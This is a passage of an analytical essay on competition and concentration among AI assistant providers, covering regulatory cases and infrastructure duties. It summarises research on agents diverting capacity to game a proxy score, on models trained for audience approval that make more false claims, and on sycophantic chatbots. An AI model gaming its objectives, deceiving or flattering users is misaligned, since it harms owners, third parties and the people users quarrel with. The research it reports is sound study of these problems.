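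The largest current case is Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face, the site where many people download open models, for about $12.9 billion. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The two companies sell different things, so the merger would not raise the concentration index in either market. Nvidia promises that Hugging Face will keep working with rival chip, cloud and AI companies. Ten civil society organisations told European regulators that the deal could replace dependence on a few models with dependence on one company's chips.

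The Justice Department's questions go beyond this deal. 鲍 writes in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, that officials want to know whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment. 鲍 also notes that Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing.

A shared base model affects A more directly than shared chips do, because the base model's values can carry over into every product that uses it. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. Counting Copilot and ChatGPT as one source would add 2 × 58.2 × 4.1 = 477 points to the index, raising it to about 4,580. How to count such products depends on how much each company changes the model it starts from.

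### Defaults on phones and at work

Many people use whatever assistant comes with their phone. Android runs on about 60% of smartphones in the European Union, and Google makes both Android and the assistant Gemini. TechSpot's *The EU is forcing Google to give rival AI assistants the same* (2026) reports that the EU has ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has.

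Britain's competition regulator instead wants Google to include AI assistants on the screens where Android and Chrome users choose a search engine, according to Telecompaper's *UK wants Google to add AI assistants to Android, Chrome search choice*. Google is contesting the plan, while OpenAI wants more assistants to qualify. The search company DuckDuckGo objects that the method for allocating places could favour large AI apps, as EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reports. If DuckDuckGo is right, the screen would make it easier to move from Gemini to ChatGPT but would do little to help a user who needs Magisterium AI.

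Default placement does not guarantee success. Three-quarters of American users had tried Gemini in the month before Zou's survey, but only a quarter relied on it most, and ChatGPT leads even though it has no phone operating system of its own. Defaults may matter more at work. Employers or schools provide 72% of Copilot's paid plans, compared with 21% of ChatGPT's, so a survey of personal preferences understates how many people use Copilot because somebody else bought it.

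### Falling prices and open models

The market for models looks much more competitive than the market for chips. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. It also found that the number of developers offering the best available quality at some price has risen from two to eight in three years. Most leave that group within months.

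The OECD's quality-adjusted price index also fell by nearly 80% over the same period, so work that cost $100 at the start cost a little over $20 at the end. Users do not always save money, because AI agents process far more text per task than simple chatbots. If that $100 job now takes ten times as much text, it costs about $200.

Cheap models make it easier to serve a small group. Suppose 20,000 people would each pay €5 a month for an assistant that follows Catholic teaching. That €1.2 million a year would fall far short of the cost of building a leading model from scratch, but it could pay a small team to fine-tune and run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The assistant may inherit faults from the model it is built on, so ten such assistants built on the same model could give different answers about assisted dying and still make the same mistakes about medicine.

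Open-weight models also give users a fallback. The best are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. That may be good enough for advice about a dying parent, but not for a programmer whose competitors have something better. Once A has downloaded a copy, no provider can change or withdraw it. This limits how badly a provider can treat A, if A has the skill and equipment to run the model or can find a company that will.

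The OECD agrees that open models have lowered the cost of entry and put pressure on prices, but warns that they can also draw developers into one company's bundle of products. *Competition in Generative AI*, published by the European policy think tank cep, also finds that model development has become more competitive. cep's concerns now include AI agents and the way personal data ties users to a platform. Most people can therefore end up relying on one company even in a market with many good models.

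### Governments that narrow the choice

Governments can remove alternatives that the market would have kept. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In August a judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation, under a different law, unlawful.

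On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

The Pentagon could have simply stopped buying Claude, which would have been ordinary customer exit. The designation goes further by also restricting defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but it does not stop A from using Claude. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If other providers conclude the same, they may drop limits that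 set their systems apart, which would reduce the variety available to everyone. It is too early to tell whether any provider has done so.

American chip rules affect the Chinese developers behind the best open-weight models. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. With one release a year instead of two, its newest model would be six months old on average rather than three. That is a modest loss for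 most users, unless the slower pace also makes each new model a smaller improvement.

China may also restrict exports. In October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. A could therefore keep using a Chinese model that is already available. But if China refused licences for the model's successors and no other developer offered a replacement, a fallback that is six months behind today would be about eighteen months behind in a year.

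### How much concentration should count

An index of 4,100 should weaken the switching argument only slightly when the complaint is about fit. A needs only one suitable system that will last, so it matters little to A whether ChatGPT has 58% of users or 20%. If no system suits A, the argument fails however low the index is. If exactly one does, the argument works today but could fail next year, so the provider of the general chatbot should not treat the matter as settled. If two do, and they have different owners, base models and cloud companies, A's position is fairly secure.

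The index should count for much more when most users share a complaint, such as one about a price rise or a sudden drop in quality, because rivals then have to absorb a large part of the market at once. If everyone who mainly uses ChatGPT left, the other assistants would have to grow by 139%, since 58.2/41.8 ≈ 1.39. In a market of six equal firms, the other five would have to grow by only 20% if everyone left one of them. The tenth of ChatGPT's users who might share A's view would add 14% to its rivals, which they could absorb far more easily. So in a concentrated market, exit can fail when most users want to leave, even if it works for a minority, particularly when chips are scarce.

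Shared chips and cloud services mainly reduce confidence that an alternative will survive. A shared base model can defeat the argument today if it causes the fault that A wants to escape. Default placement weakens the argument for people who have never looked beyond the assistant on their phone, but it hardly matters for A, who has already looked. Government restrictions defeat the argument for the people they already cover, such as a defence contractor's employee who wants to use Claude on a Pentagon project. A proposal such as China's should make a provider less confident that its users will still have an alternative next year, but it does not remove the one they have now.

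## When one AI system becomes infrastructure

Even in a very concentrated market, A can leave a chatbot as long as one suitable alternative remains. But if clinics, banks and government offices started to deal with people through one particular AI system, A could leave it only by losing easy access to all of them. The system would then be infrastructure, like the water supply, because people would need it for ordinary life and have no practical substitute.

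### Four tests

Four questions help to decide whether a system has reached that point:

1. **Do people need it?** Someone who gives it up must lose something important, such as medical care or dealings with the tax office, and not just some convenience.
2. **Do they lack a practical substitute?** A substitute has to do the same job for the same person at a bearable cost.
3. **Would a second one cost too much to build?** A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than several firms could.
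4. **Do others build on it?** Businesses and public offices may have products, records and procedures that stop working without it.

An AI system is infrastructure today for anyone who needs it and has no substitute. The cost of duplicating the system and the number of things that depend on it are signs of how long that will last.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the formal condition for natural monopoly as *C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂), where *C* is the cost of production and *Q* is a total output that could be split into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂. If a railway line costs €100 million to build and €1 for each passenger it carries, one line carries 10 million passengers for €110 million, while two lines that carry 5 million each cost €210 million in total.

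General-purpose chatbots do not currently pass all four tests. ChatGPT is the main assistant of most American AI users, but about three-quarters of them had also used Gemini in the month before Zou's survey, so few would lack an alternative if they lost it. The answer can be different for a business. A start-up that has built its product around one provider's model may not survive losing it, even if the start-up's customers could easily use something else.

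### A hundred offices

Suppose A has one dealing with each of 100 offices, and each office accepts only AI assistants it has connected to its own computers. All 100 accept assistant X, but only 10 accept a rival that would handle every dealing as A wants. If all dealings matter equally and A has to choose one assistant, A will stay with X even if X handles 89 of the 100 dealings badly, because the 11 it handles well still outnumber the rival's 10.

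| Offices that accept the rival | A leaves X only if its fit is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 90 | 90% |
| 100 | 100% |

This is a network effect: a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Offices connect to X because their clients use it, and clients use X because offices accept it. Suppose that connecting to an assistant costs an office €5,000 and saves it €10 for every client who uses that assistant. The office will not connect to the rival until 500 of its clients use it, and each of those clients has a reason to wait until offices connect, so both keep waiting even if the rival would suit the clients better.

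A could use the rival for 10 offices and X for the other 90. If *f* is 30%, this raises the number of dealings that go well from 30 to 37, but 63 still go badly. Similarly, in many American towns around 1900, two telephone companies ran networks that did not connect to each other, so shops paid for two telephones to reach all their customers.

### Duties on railways and telephone companies

Legislators and courts have dealt with such problems for more than a century, and four of the duties they developed could apply to AI.

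**Common carriage** requires a company to serve anyone who will pay, on reasonable terms. The US Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required reasonable railway rates and banned undue preference for particular customers. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* notes that telegraph and telephone companies later had to provide non-discriminatory access, and proposes the same requirement for AI models.

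Under this duty, X's provider would have to serve A at the same price and quality as anyone else, whatever A believes. X could still refuse to forge a signature, just as carriers could turn away dangerous goods, but the provider would have to cite a published rule that it applies to everyone. If X refused to help A write to the dying father, A could at least find out whether the reason was safety or a contestable view of family pressure. The duty would not change X's advice, because it only requires the provider to offer everyone the same service.

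**Universal service** extends a network to people whom a company would not choose to serve. Telephone companies served remote farms at affordable prices, partly at other customers' expense. For an AI system's values, the nearest equivalent is a service that people with unusual views can use, which probably means one with settings they can adjust. In the earlier example, a setting for 100 of the 1,000 users cost €10,000, while letting those users move cost €3,000. If the system is infrastructure, they have nowhere to move to. The setting would cost €10 per user if all 1,000 shared the expense.

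*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposes an "inference commons", a shared pool of models and computing resources open to all citizens and public institutions. This would guarantee access, but somebody would still have to decide what values the shared models start with.

**The essential facilities doctrine** protects competitors. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ordered a group of railways that controlled the bridges and terminals at St Louis to admit other railways on fair terms. In a 1983 case between the telephone companies MCI and AT&T, an appeals court said the doctrine applies when a monopolist controls the facility, a competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it, and the monopolist has refused access but could feasibly grant it. Applied to X, the doctrine would help A only if it let in a competitor whose values were closer to A's than X's are.

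American courts have become wary of this doctrine. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust claim that the telephone company Verizon had given rivals poor access to its network, partly because telecoms regulators were already policing that access. But the Court added, in a passage quoted in *Clarifying Trinko as Precedent in EHR and AI Memory Duty to Deal* (2025), that antitrust law can be worth its disadvantages where nothing in the regulations "performs the antitrust function". No American regulator oversees access to AI models the way telecoms regulators oversee access to telephone networks, so the ruling leaves more room for a claim against an AI provider than its reputation suggests.

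**Interconnection** requires a network to pass traffic to and from its rivals. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to do this. If X's provider had to pass requests from rival assistants to the offices, A's preferred assistant would reach all 100. A could then leave X as soon as the rival fitted even slightly better. Because no official would have to judge X's values, interconnection is the most promising of the four duties for people who disagree about those values. But every connection is a possible route for fraud, and somebody has to set the technical rules. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), which draws lessons from the 1996 Act, advises regulating how the owners of AI behave, because the technology changes too quickly for detailed specifications.

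### Neutral, adjustable or democratically directed

Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, argue that companies that provide AI models should not discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed or quality. The rule would also cover the provider's own products. Their main case is Windsurf, a start-up whose AI coding agent used an Anthropic model by default. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Anthropic's executives said they did not want to help their chief competitor, but Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic also sells a coding agent. They accept some exceptions to the rule, such as denying service to terrorists or slowing down spammers.

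A has an interest in this kind of neutrality. If a Catholic assistant runs on a large provider's model, the rule stops the provider from cutting the assistant off to protect its own chatbot. But the rule requires neutrality only between customers, not between values. A telephone company can carry A's calls to a priest and a doctor without taking a view on what they say, but a chatbot composes the advice itself, and advice about an assisted death has to start from some view of what matters. Even a chatbot that tried to list every view would have to decide which to include and how much space to give each.

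Leibo and colleagues are among those who defend adjustable systems, and they want communities to be able to customise the AI they use. For A this is the most attractive of the three positions, because X could keep its connections to all 100 offices and still advise A from Catholic teaching. Whether this is possible depends on how far a model can be adjusted. Park distinguishes three levels of control. The vendor trains values into the model, the organisation that buys it writes instructions and designs workflows, and the user asks questions. Instructions can change the model's behaviour only within limits the vendor has set.

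Park also notes that widening those limits trades some safety for flexibility. Training a model to resist harmful requests also makes it resist some legitimate ones, perhaps including A's letter to the father. A law requiring providers to offer settings would therefore have to specify which limits they may keep.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach*, come closest to defending democratic direction. They would apply the law of networks, platforms and utilities to AI, along with industrial policy and public options (government services offered alongside private ones). Goldstein and Salib, who oppose this programme, list democratic governance requirements among the measures its supporters want governments to consider. Democratic direction is attractive because voters, unlike customers, can influence a decision even when they have no alternative provider.

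But A's group is only a tenth of the population, so it could be outvoted as easily as it could fail to persuade a company. Democratic direction fits best where one rule must apply to everyone, such as what X must refuse to do or which assistants it must connect to. On assisted dying, X can give different people different advice, so a majority has much less reason to choose one starting point for all. This makes the three positions more compatible than they look. A legislature could require equal access for customers and adjustable advice for users, and put to a vote only the limits that no setting may change.

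### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The clearest test of these duties so far concerns WhatsApp, the messaging service into which its owner, Meta, has built its own assistant, Meta AI. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened an investigation in July 2025, warning that users might become "locked in" to Meta AI because its answers seem to improve as it learns about them. On 15 October, Meta introduced terms that banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the ban applied to new entrants at once and to existing ones from 15 January 2026, and that the Italian authority described WhatsApp as infrastructure with over 37 million users in Italy.

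On 24 December 2025, Italy's regulator ordered Meta to suspend the WhatsApp terms that barred rival AI chatbots (*A576*, 2025). Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" and said that chatbots strained systems not designed for them (Reuters, *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025). In March 2026 Meta readmitted rival assistants throughout Europe, but charged them a fee. The European Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The day before, Italy had announced that it was closing its own case because the Commission had extended its investigation to Italian territory (Armellini, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp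 AI bot*, 2026).

The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Ribera (2026) explained in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the market might otherwise have "tipped" towards one company before the Commission could finish. The Commission had last imposed interim measures in 2019. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach". Meta objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a service that many European businesses pay for.

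WhatsApp would probably fail a strict version of the substitute test, since users can open Magisterium AI in a browser and ChatGPT became the most popular assistant mainly through its own website and app. But MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission's full decision, published in October 2026, rejected Meta's argument that rivals did not need WhatsApp.

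In a ruling about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court held that a dominant company may have to open a platform it built for others to use, even if they could do business without it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that Meta's ban is a refusal to open such a platform. A regulator can therefore act before a platform becomes indispensable, which is sensible if waiting would let it become so. But this also means that an access order does not prove that users have no alternative.

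The order also does not change Meta AI's values. It helps people who would use another assistant but never look beyond WhatsApp for one, though not those who are badly served by every assistant on WhatsApp.

### Assistants built into phones

An assistant on a phone is much more useful if it can respond to a spoken word, read the screen and operate other apps. On Android, these abilities have been almost exclusive to Google's Gemini. On 16 July 2026, the EU ordered Google to give rivals equal access to 11 Android features free of charge, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027. By August 2028, a phone must also be able to listen for several assistants' wake words at once. A user could then have one wake word for a Catholic assistant and another for a general one.

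The decision limits the reasons Google may give for a refusal. For five sensitive features, such as controlling other apps, Google may require assistants to meet privacy, security and integrity standards but may not add commercial conditions. Independent bodies, as well as Google, will certify assistants, and each application must get an answer within four weeks. This is a modern form of the old duty to explain refusals, although it protects the makers of assistants, not their users.

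Google's main objection is security. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's warning that giving outside apps such deep access bypasses the phone's safeguards. This is a serious concern, because an assistant that can place orders could buy something its owner did not ask for. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google challenged the requirements in court in September.

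Apple responded to the same law by announcing in June 2026 that its new Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple blames regulators for rejecting all its proposals to launch Siri AI while safely supporting other assistants. The EU replied that Apple was responsible for making products that follow the rules, according to Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* that the new Siri was still unavailable on those devices on 1 July. European iPhone users therefore had one fewer assistant, at least for a time, because of a duty meant to widen their choice.

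### One model for a whole government

Governments can also turn a model into infrastructure by buying it. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, arranged for each agency to be able to get ChatGPT Enterprise for one dollar for a year. It made similarly cheap deals with Anthropic and Google the same month, so agencies had a choice.

A government that settled on one vendor would recreate the example of the 100 offices. Park calls the result "stacked delegation", because officials delegate judgement to a model whose limits the vendor controls, yet remain responsible for the decisions. If each department also built its forms and records around that model, replacing it would require work across the whole government. Buying from two vendors and keeping records in formats that either model can use would cost more at first but keep a later change affordable.

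### The case against treating AI as a utility

Goldstein and Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly. Training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but they say a company can train an equally good one six months later for a fraction of the price, and many such models are free to download. They also say user data matters less than it did. Developers now improve models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers, so a company with more users does not automatically get a better model.

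These are good reasons to doubt that any company will be the only one able to build a capable model, but they do less to address the problem of the 100 offices. A free, equally capable copy of X would still reach only the offices that had connected to it, and those connections are hard to duplicate. Goldstein and Salib deliberately limit their analysis to the market for general-purpose models, and acknowledge that this leaves out the effects of one company owning several layers of the industry. The WhatsApp and Android disputes are about such effects.

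Ramzanali and Rajan add that rapid changes in the leading company could produce a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for a few months. That may be long enough to ruin a start-up that loses access, though most chatbot users could wait six months for a cheaper equivalent.

Goldstein and Salib also object that utility rules could do damage even if AI companies had some market power. The prospect of temporary monopoly profits encourages companies to invest in better models, much as patents encourage invention, so controls on price and quality could lead to higher prices and worse models in the long run. Their preferred policy is to do nothing, "at least for now".

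Utility rules can also protect the leading companies from competition. In the 1950s, AT&T banned the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The federal regulator sided with AT&T, and customers were not allowed to use the device until its maker won in court in 1956. Fixed compliance costs have a similar effect. If a set of rules costs every provider €5 million a year, a company with 500 million users pays one cent per user. But the Catholic assistant imagined earlier, with 20,000 subscribers and an income of €1.2 million, would have to close.

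This is a strong objection to imposing the same duties on every provider, but a much weaker one to duties that apply only to a company that controls access. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) compares several ways to regulate the supply of AI models to other businesses and recommends equal-treatment duties that begin only when there are observable signs of a problem. It advises against setting prices by cost because this reduces innovation, and treats breaking companies up as a last resort. Ordinary antitrust cases are more flexible but take five to ten years, by which time all 100 offices might have connected to X.

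## What users' choices and provider competition do to other people

If all 100 offices accepted every assistant, A could leave X without losing anything, which would settle A's own complaint. But this change would not establish premise 4 of the switching argument, that X does not harm people who have left it or never used it, because A's options don't affect what other people's systems do.

### Losses that fall on everyone

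*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which premise 4 fails. Companies give computing capacity to AI agents, and each agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. The unauthorised task earns the agent a "proxy score", which the company's owner does not value. The owner knows that the agent does this but cannot control how it uses the capacity.

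Let *b* be the capacity that one agent diverts and *X* the total that all agents divert. An agent that diverts anything keeps going until

*m*(*X*) × Π*ₐ* = ψ / (*b*₀ + *b*)

The left side is the profit the company can expect from one more unit of useful work. Π*ₐ* is that profit before any disaster, and *m*(*X*) is the share of income people expect to keep after allowing for disasters. The right side is what one more diverted unit adds to the proxy score. The agent puts more weight on the score when ψ is larger, and *b*₀ sets how quickly the extra score shrinks as diversion grows.

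When agents divert more away from useful work, prices push them back towards it. Companies have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer AI both make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable.

Common risk, by contrast, encourages diversion. Diversion raises the chance of a loss that spreads beyond one company, and Pinter cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's agents. Such a loss cuts profits but doesn't change the proxy score, so an agent that expects one gives up less by diverting. In one of Pinter's examples, when agents divert about 35% of capacity, the last unit of useful work is worth roughly 40% more than with no diversion. But people expect to keep only 18% of their income, and that expected loss far outweighs the gain.

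Diversion can encourage more diversion, so the same economy can settle at different levels of it. In this example, where a common loss destroys 99% of income, the condition holds at three levels. The last two columns are percentages of what the economy would produce with no diversion.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss | Expected income after losses |
|---|---|---|---|
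| 3% | 14% | 99 | 86 |
| 35% | 83% | 92 | 16 |
| 87% | 99% | 66 | 1.5 |

The middle level is unstable because small errors in agents' expectations grow until the economy moves away from it. Away from that level, expectations are self-fulfilling. Agents that expect little diversion divert little because they have profits worth protecting, while agents that expect a lot of diversion divert a lot.

Suppose the economy has 10,000 such companies, all at the 3% level, and one of them switches to an agent that never diverts. Its own output rises slightly. The 14% chance of a common loss falls by about a thousandth of a percentage point, so everyone, including the company that switched, is almost as exposed as before. Pinter leaves competition between AI providers to future work and suggests that switching could be another source of discipline. Switching probably could help limit the part of the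 damage that an owner bears, but an owner gains almost nothing by paying extra to protect everyone else.

Having many independent agents can even increase diversion. With the numbers in the table, a single controller of every agent would divert nothing, because the whole fall in profits would count against its own objective. But Pinter finds that concentrated control can also raise diversion, because a large controller takes into account that diversion holds down the wages its clients pay.

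In another of Pinter's examples, companies install 1 unit of AI capacity when people would be best off with about 0.86. A coordinated cut can correct this, but one company's exit cannot. In an economy with two industries, however, expanding AI in one can draw the other industry's agents back to useful work, so cutting capacity in both industries is not always right.

The size of these effects is guesswork. Pinter obtained parameter values by asking four language models, three times each, about an imaginary population of 10,000 software companies. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium, in which agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity and the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The low diversion is largely an input, because most of the answers directly stated how much agents would divert if there were no common risk. The language models also supplied 36 scenarios,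 and the chance of a common loss is about 68% in one and 83% in another. All these figures rest on opinions from the kind of system whose behaviour is in question, so they illustrate Pinter's model but don't measure real effects.

### Competing for approval

Competition can also change how systems behave. In the theorem about rival providers, competition improved advice because users could judge its quality. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when an audience judges only the message in front of it.

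El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model simulated an audience of 20 members of the public, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions and, in one variant, on the audience's reasons as well. They then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and used a larger model to look for harmful content. The table gives the results for the variant that included reasons.

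| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

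False claims rose in five of the six cases even though the models were told to stay truthful. The campaign statements also contained more populist rhetoric, and the posts encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. The trained Llama's sales pitches also appealed more to real people, who preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The evidence is uneven, however. After training, Llama made about three more misleading sales pitches per 1,024, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. Its social media posts became more accurate. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of short biographies, misleading sales claims and populism again rose on average, but election disinformation did not.

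Users have no reason to leave a misaligned system if its misalignment benefits them, even when it harms other people. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention silicone. If such a claim is false and brings in orders, the seller gains, but the buyer gets the wrong case and an honest competitor loses a sale. Similarly, a misleading campaign message that helps a candidate win affects even the voters who never read it, because the winner governs them too.

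Users can also prefer a system that tells no lies but harms someone else. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a flattering chatbot ended up about 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

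When a chatbot flatters a user about a quarrel, the person who loses is the other party, who has no say in which chatbot the user consults. If two siblings fall out over their father and each consults a flattering chatbot, both could be satisfied while their father is left with children who don't speak to each other.

It is less clear whether providers will compete by flattering users more. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. People chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, and those who did tended to say it understood them best.

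Other results suggest a limit to how far competition for users makes chatbots more flattering. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found, in an experiment with 1,500 participants, that people rated an extra-flattering chatbot slightly less useful than an ordinary one and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The paper also tested 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but this slant has not grown since 2024.

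*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps to reconcile these findings. Naveed and Fain gave one model different sets of instructions and tested each version on a benchmark that repeatedly challenges a model's answers to factual questions. The version that put accuracy first scored 82%, compared with 60% for the model without special instructions. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying, but two versions that flattered more than usual earned no better ratings than the ordinary model.

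Ordinary chatbots already flatter users, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not offer one, since their neutral chatbot avoided agreeing with anybody. So users seem to penalize a system for flattering them less than they are used to, but not to reward it for flattering them more. Competition then keeps flattery roughly at its current level, because a provider that reduced it for the sake of the people its users quarrel with would risk losing customers.

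The harm to those people may be smaller than Cheng and colleagues' figures suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison group used a chatbot that resisted flattery, so the experiment does not show what people would have done without a chatbot. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make users blame the other person more than one with a neutral chatbot did.

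### The least restrictive system

A's brother can also switch after his chatbot refuses to help him forge their father's signature, and he needs only one system that will help. Suppose every chatbot refuses 99% of such requests, independently of the others. He has about a 10% chance of finding help if he can try ten chatbots, and a 63% chance if he can try a hundred. Similarity between systems leaves A without an alternative when they all fail in the same way, but it also protects the father when they all refuse the brother.

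When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on their election task, OpenAI's service rejected the job because it blocks training on election content. They could still run the experiment on Qwen and Llama, which anyone can download and train without asking. They found no comparable block on training for sales or social media.

Plural AI systems need a common minimum, a set of things that every system refuses to do. No provider can supply it alone. If refusing forgers costs a provider €1 million a year in subscriptions, and one rival accepts them, the provider loses the money without protecting the forgers' victims. If all providers refuse, none of them loses those subscriptions to a competitor. Providers may therefore welcome a shared rule that none of them would adopt alone.

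People agree less about who should write the minimum. Providers know their systems best and can change a rule within days. But their interests can influence what they call harmful, and an agreement between a few companies does not bind someone who runs a downloaded model. Cheng and colleagues suggest "external regulatory or accountability mechanisms", partly because developers have little reason to act against their users' preferences. A legislature can bind every provider in its territory, and voters can replace it. But a majority could write its contested views into the minimum, and A could not then escape them by switching systems.

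Gabriel and colleagues would look for principles that people reach through fair public deliberation. Leibo and colleagues would divide authority among many centres, which protects minorities better from a single majority. But dividing authority also makes it more likely that one centre permits what the others forbid, and that centre alone would be enough for a determined forger.

This dispute stems from disagreement about what counts as harm to other people. Hardly anyone defends forging a dying man's signature. But A might argue that every chatbot should refuse to help arrange an assisted death because a life is at stake, and the father might reply that refusing would harm him. Each could sincerely propose their view as the minimum.

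A narrow minimum would include only harms that people on both sides recognise, such as forgery, fraud and breaking into computers. It would let systems differ on assisted dying wherever the law allows it. That seems the right default, because nobody can avoid the minimum by switching systems. However, it means that some systems will help with things that many people consider grave wrongs.

### Groups that shelter from argument

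Parents who want to keep outside ideas from their children currently have to check books and films, look for alternative lessons in every subject, and live near enough like-minded families. The substitutes they find are often worse than the mainstream versions. AI could do most of this work for them. It could write gripping novels that reflect the parents' values, teach calculus well but leave evolution out of science lessons, and screen everything a child sees online. An adult member of a group could have an assistant that rebuts every challenge to the group's beliefs before the member has thought about it. Each of these systems would be well aligned with the person who chose it.

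Liberals can reply that people may choose this for themselves. People can already live among those who agree with them, teach their children at home and read a single newspaper. A company that made its users listen to opposing arguments would be deciding how they ought to think. The requirement would work only if a government banned more agreeable systems, since people could otherwise buy one elsewhere. This reply is strong for adults who know what they are giving up. It also applies easily to A, because someone who consults Magisterium AI about moral questions and a general chatbot about everything else is hardly cut off from the world.

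Ordinary chatbots do not seem to drive people apart, at least in the short run. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which way they leaned on decisions about investments, charity, public policy and other matters, then let some of them consult a chatbot. Without a chatbot, the final decisions of people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart. With an ordinary chatbot, the gap narrowed to 0.81, although 82% of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected it to widen. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments. The extra-flattering chatbot raised fewer opposing arguments, and the gap was about 1.00, nearly the same as without a chatbot.

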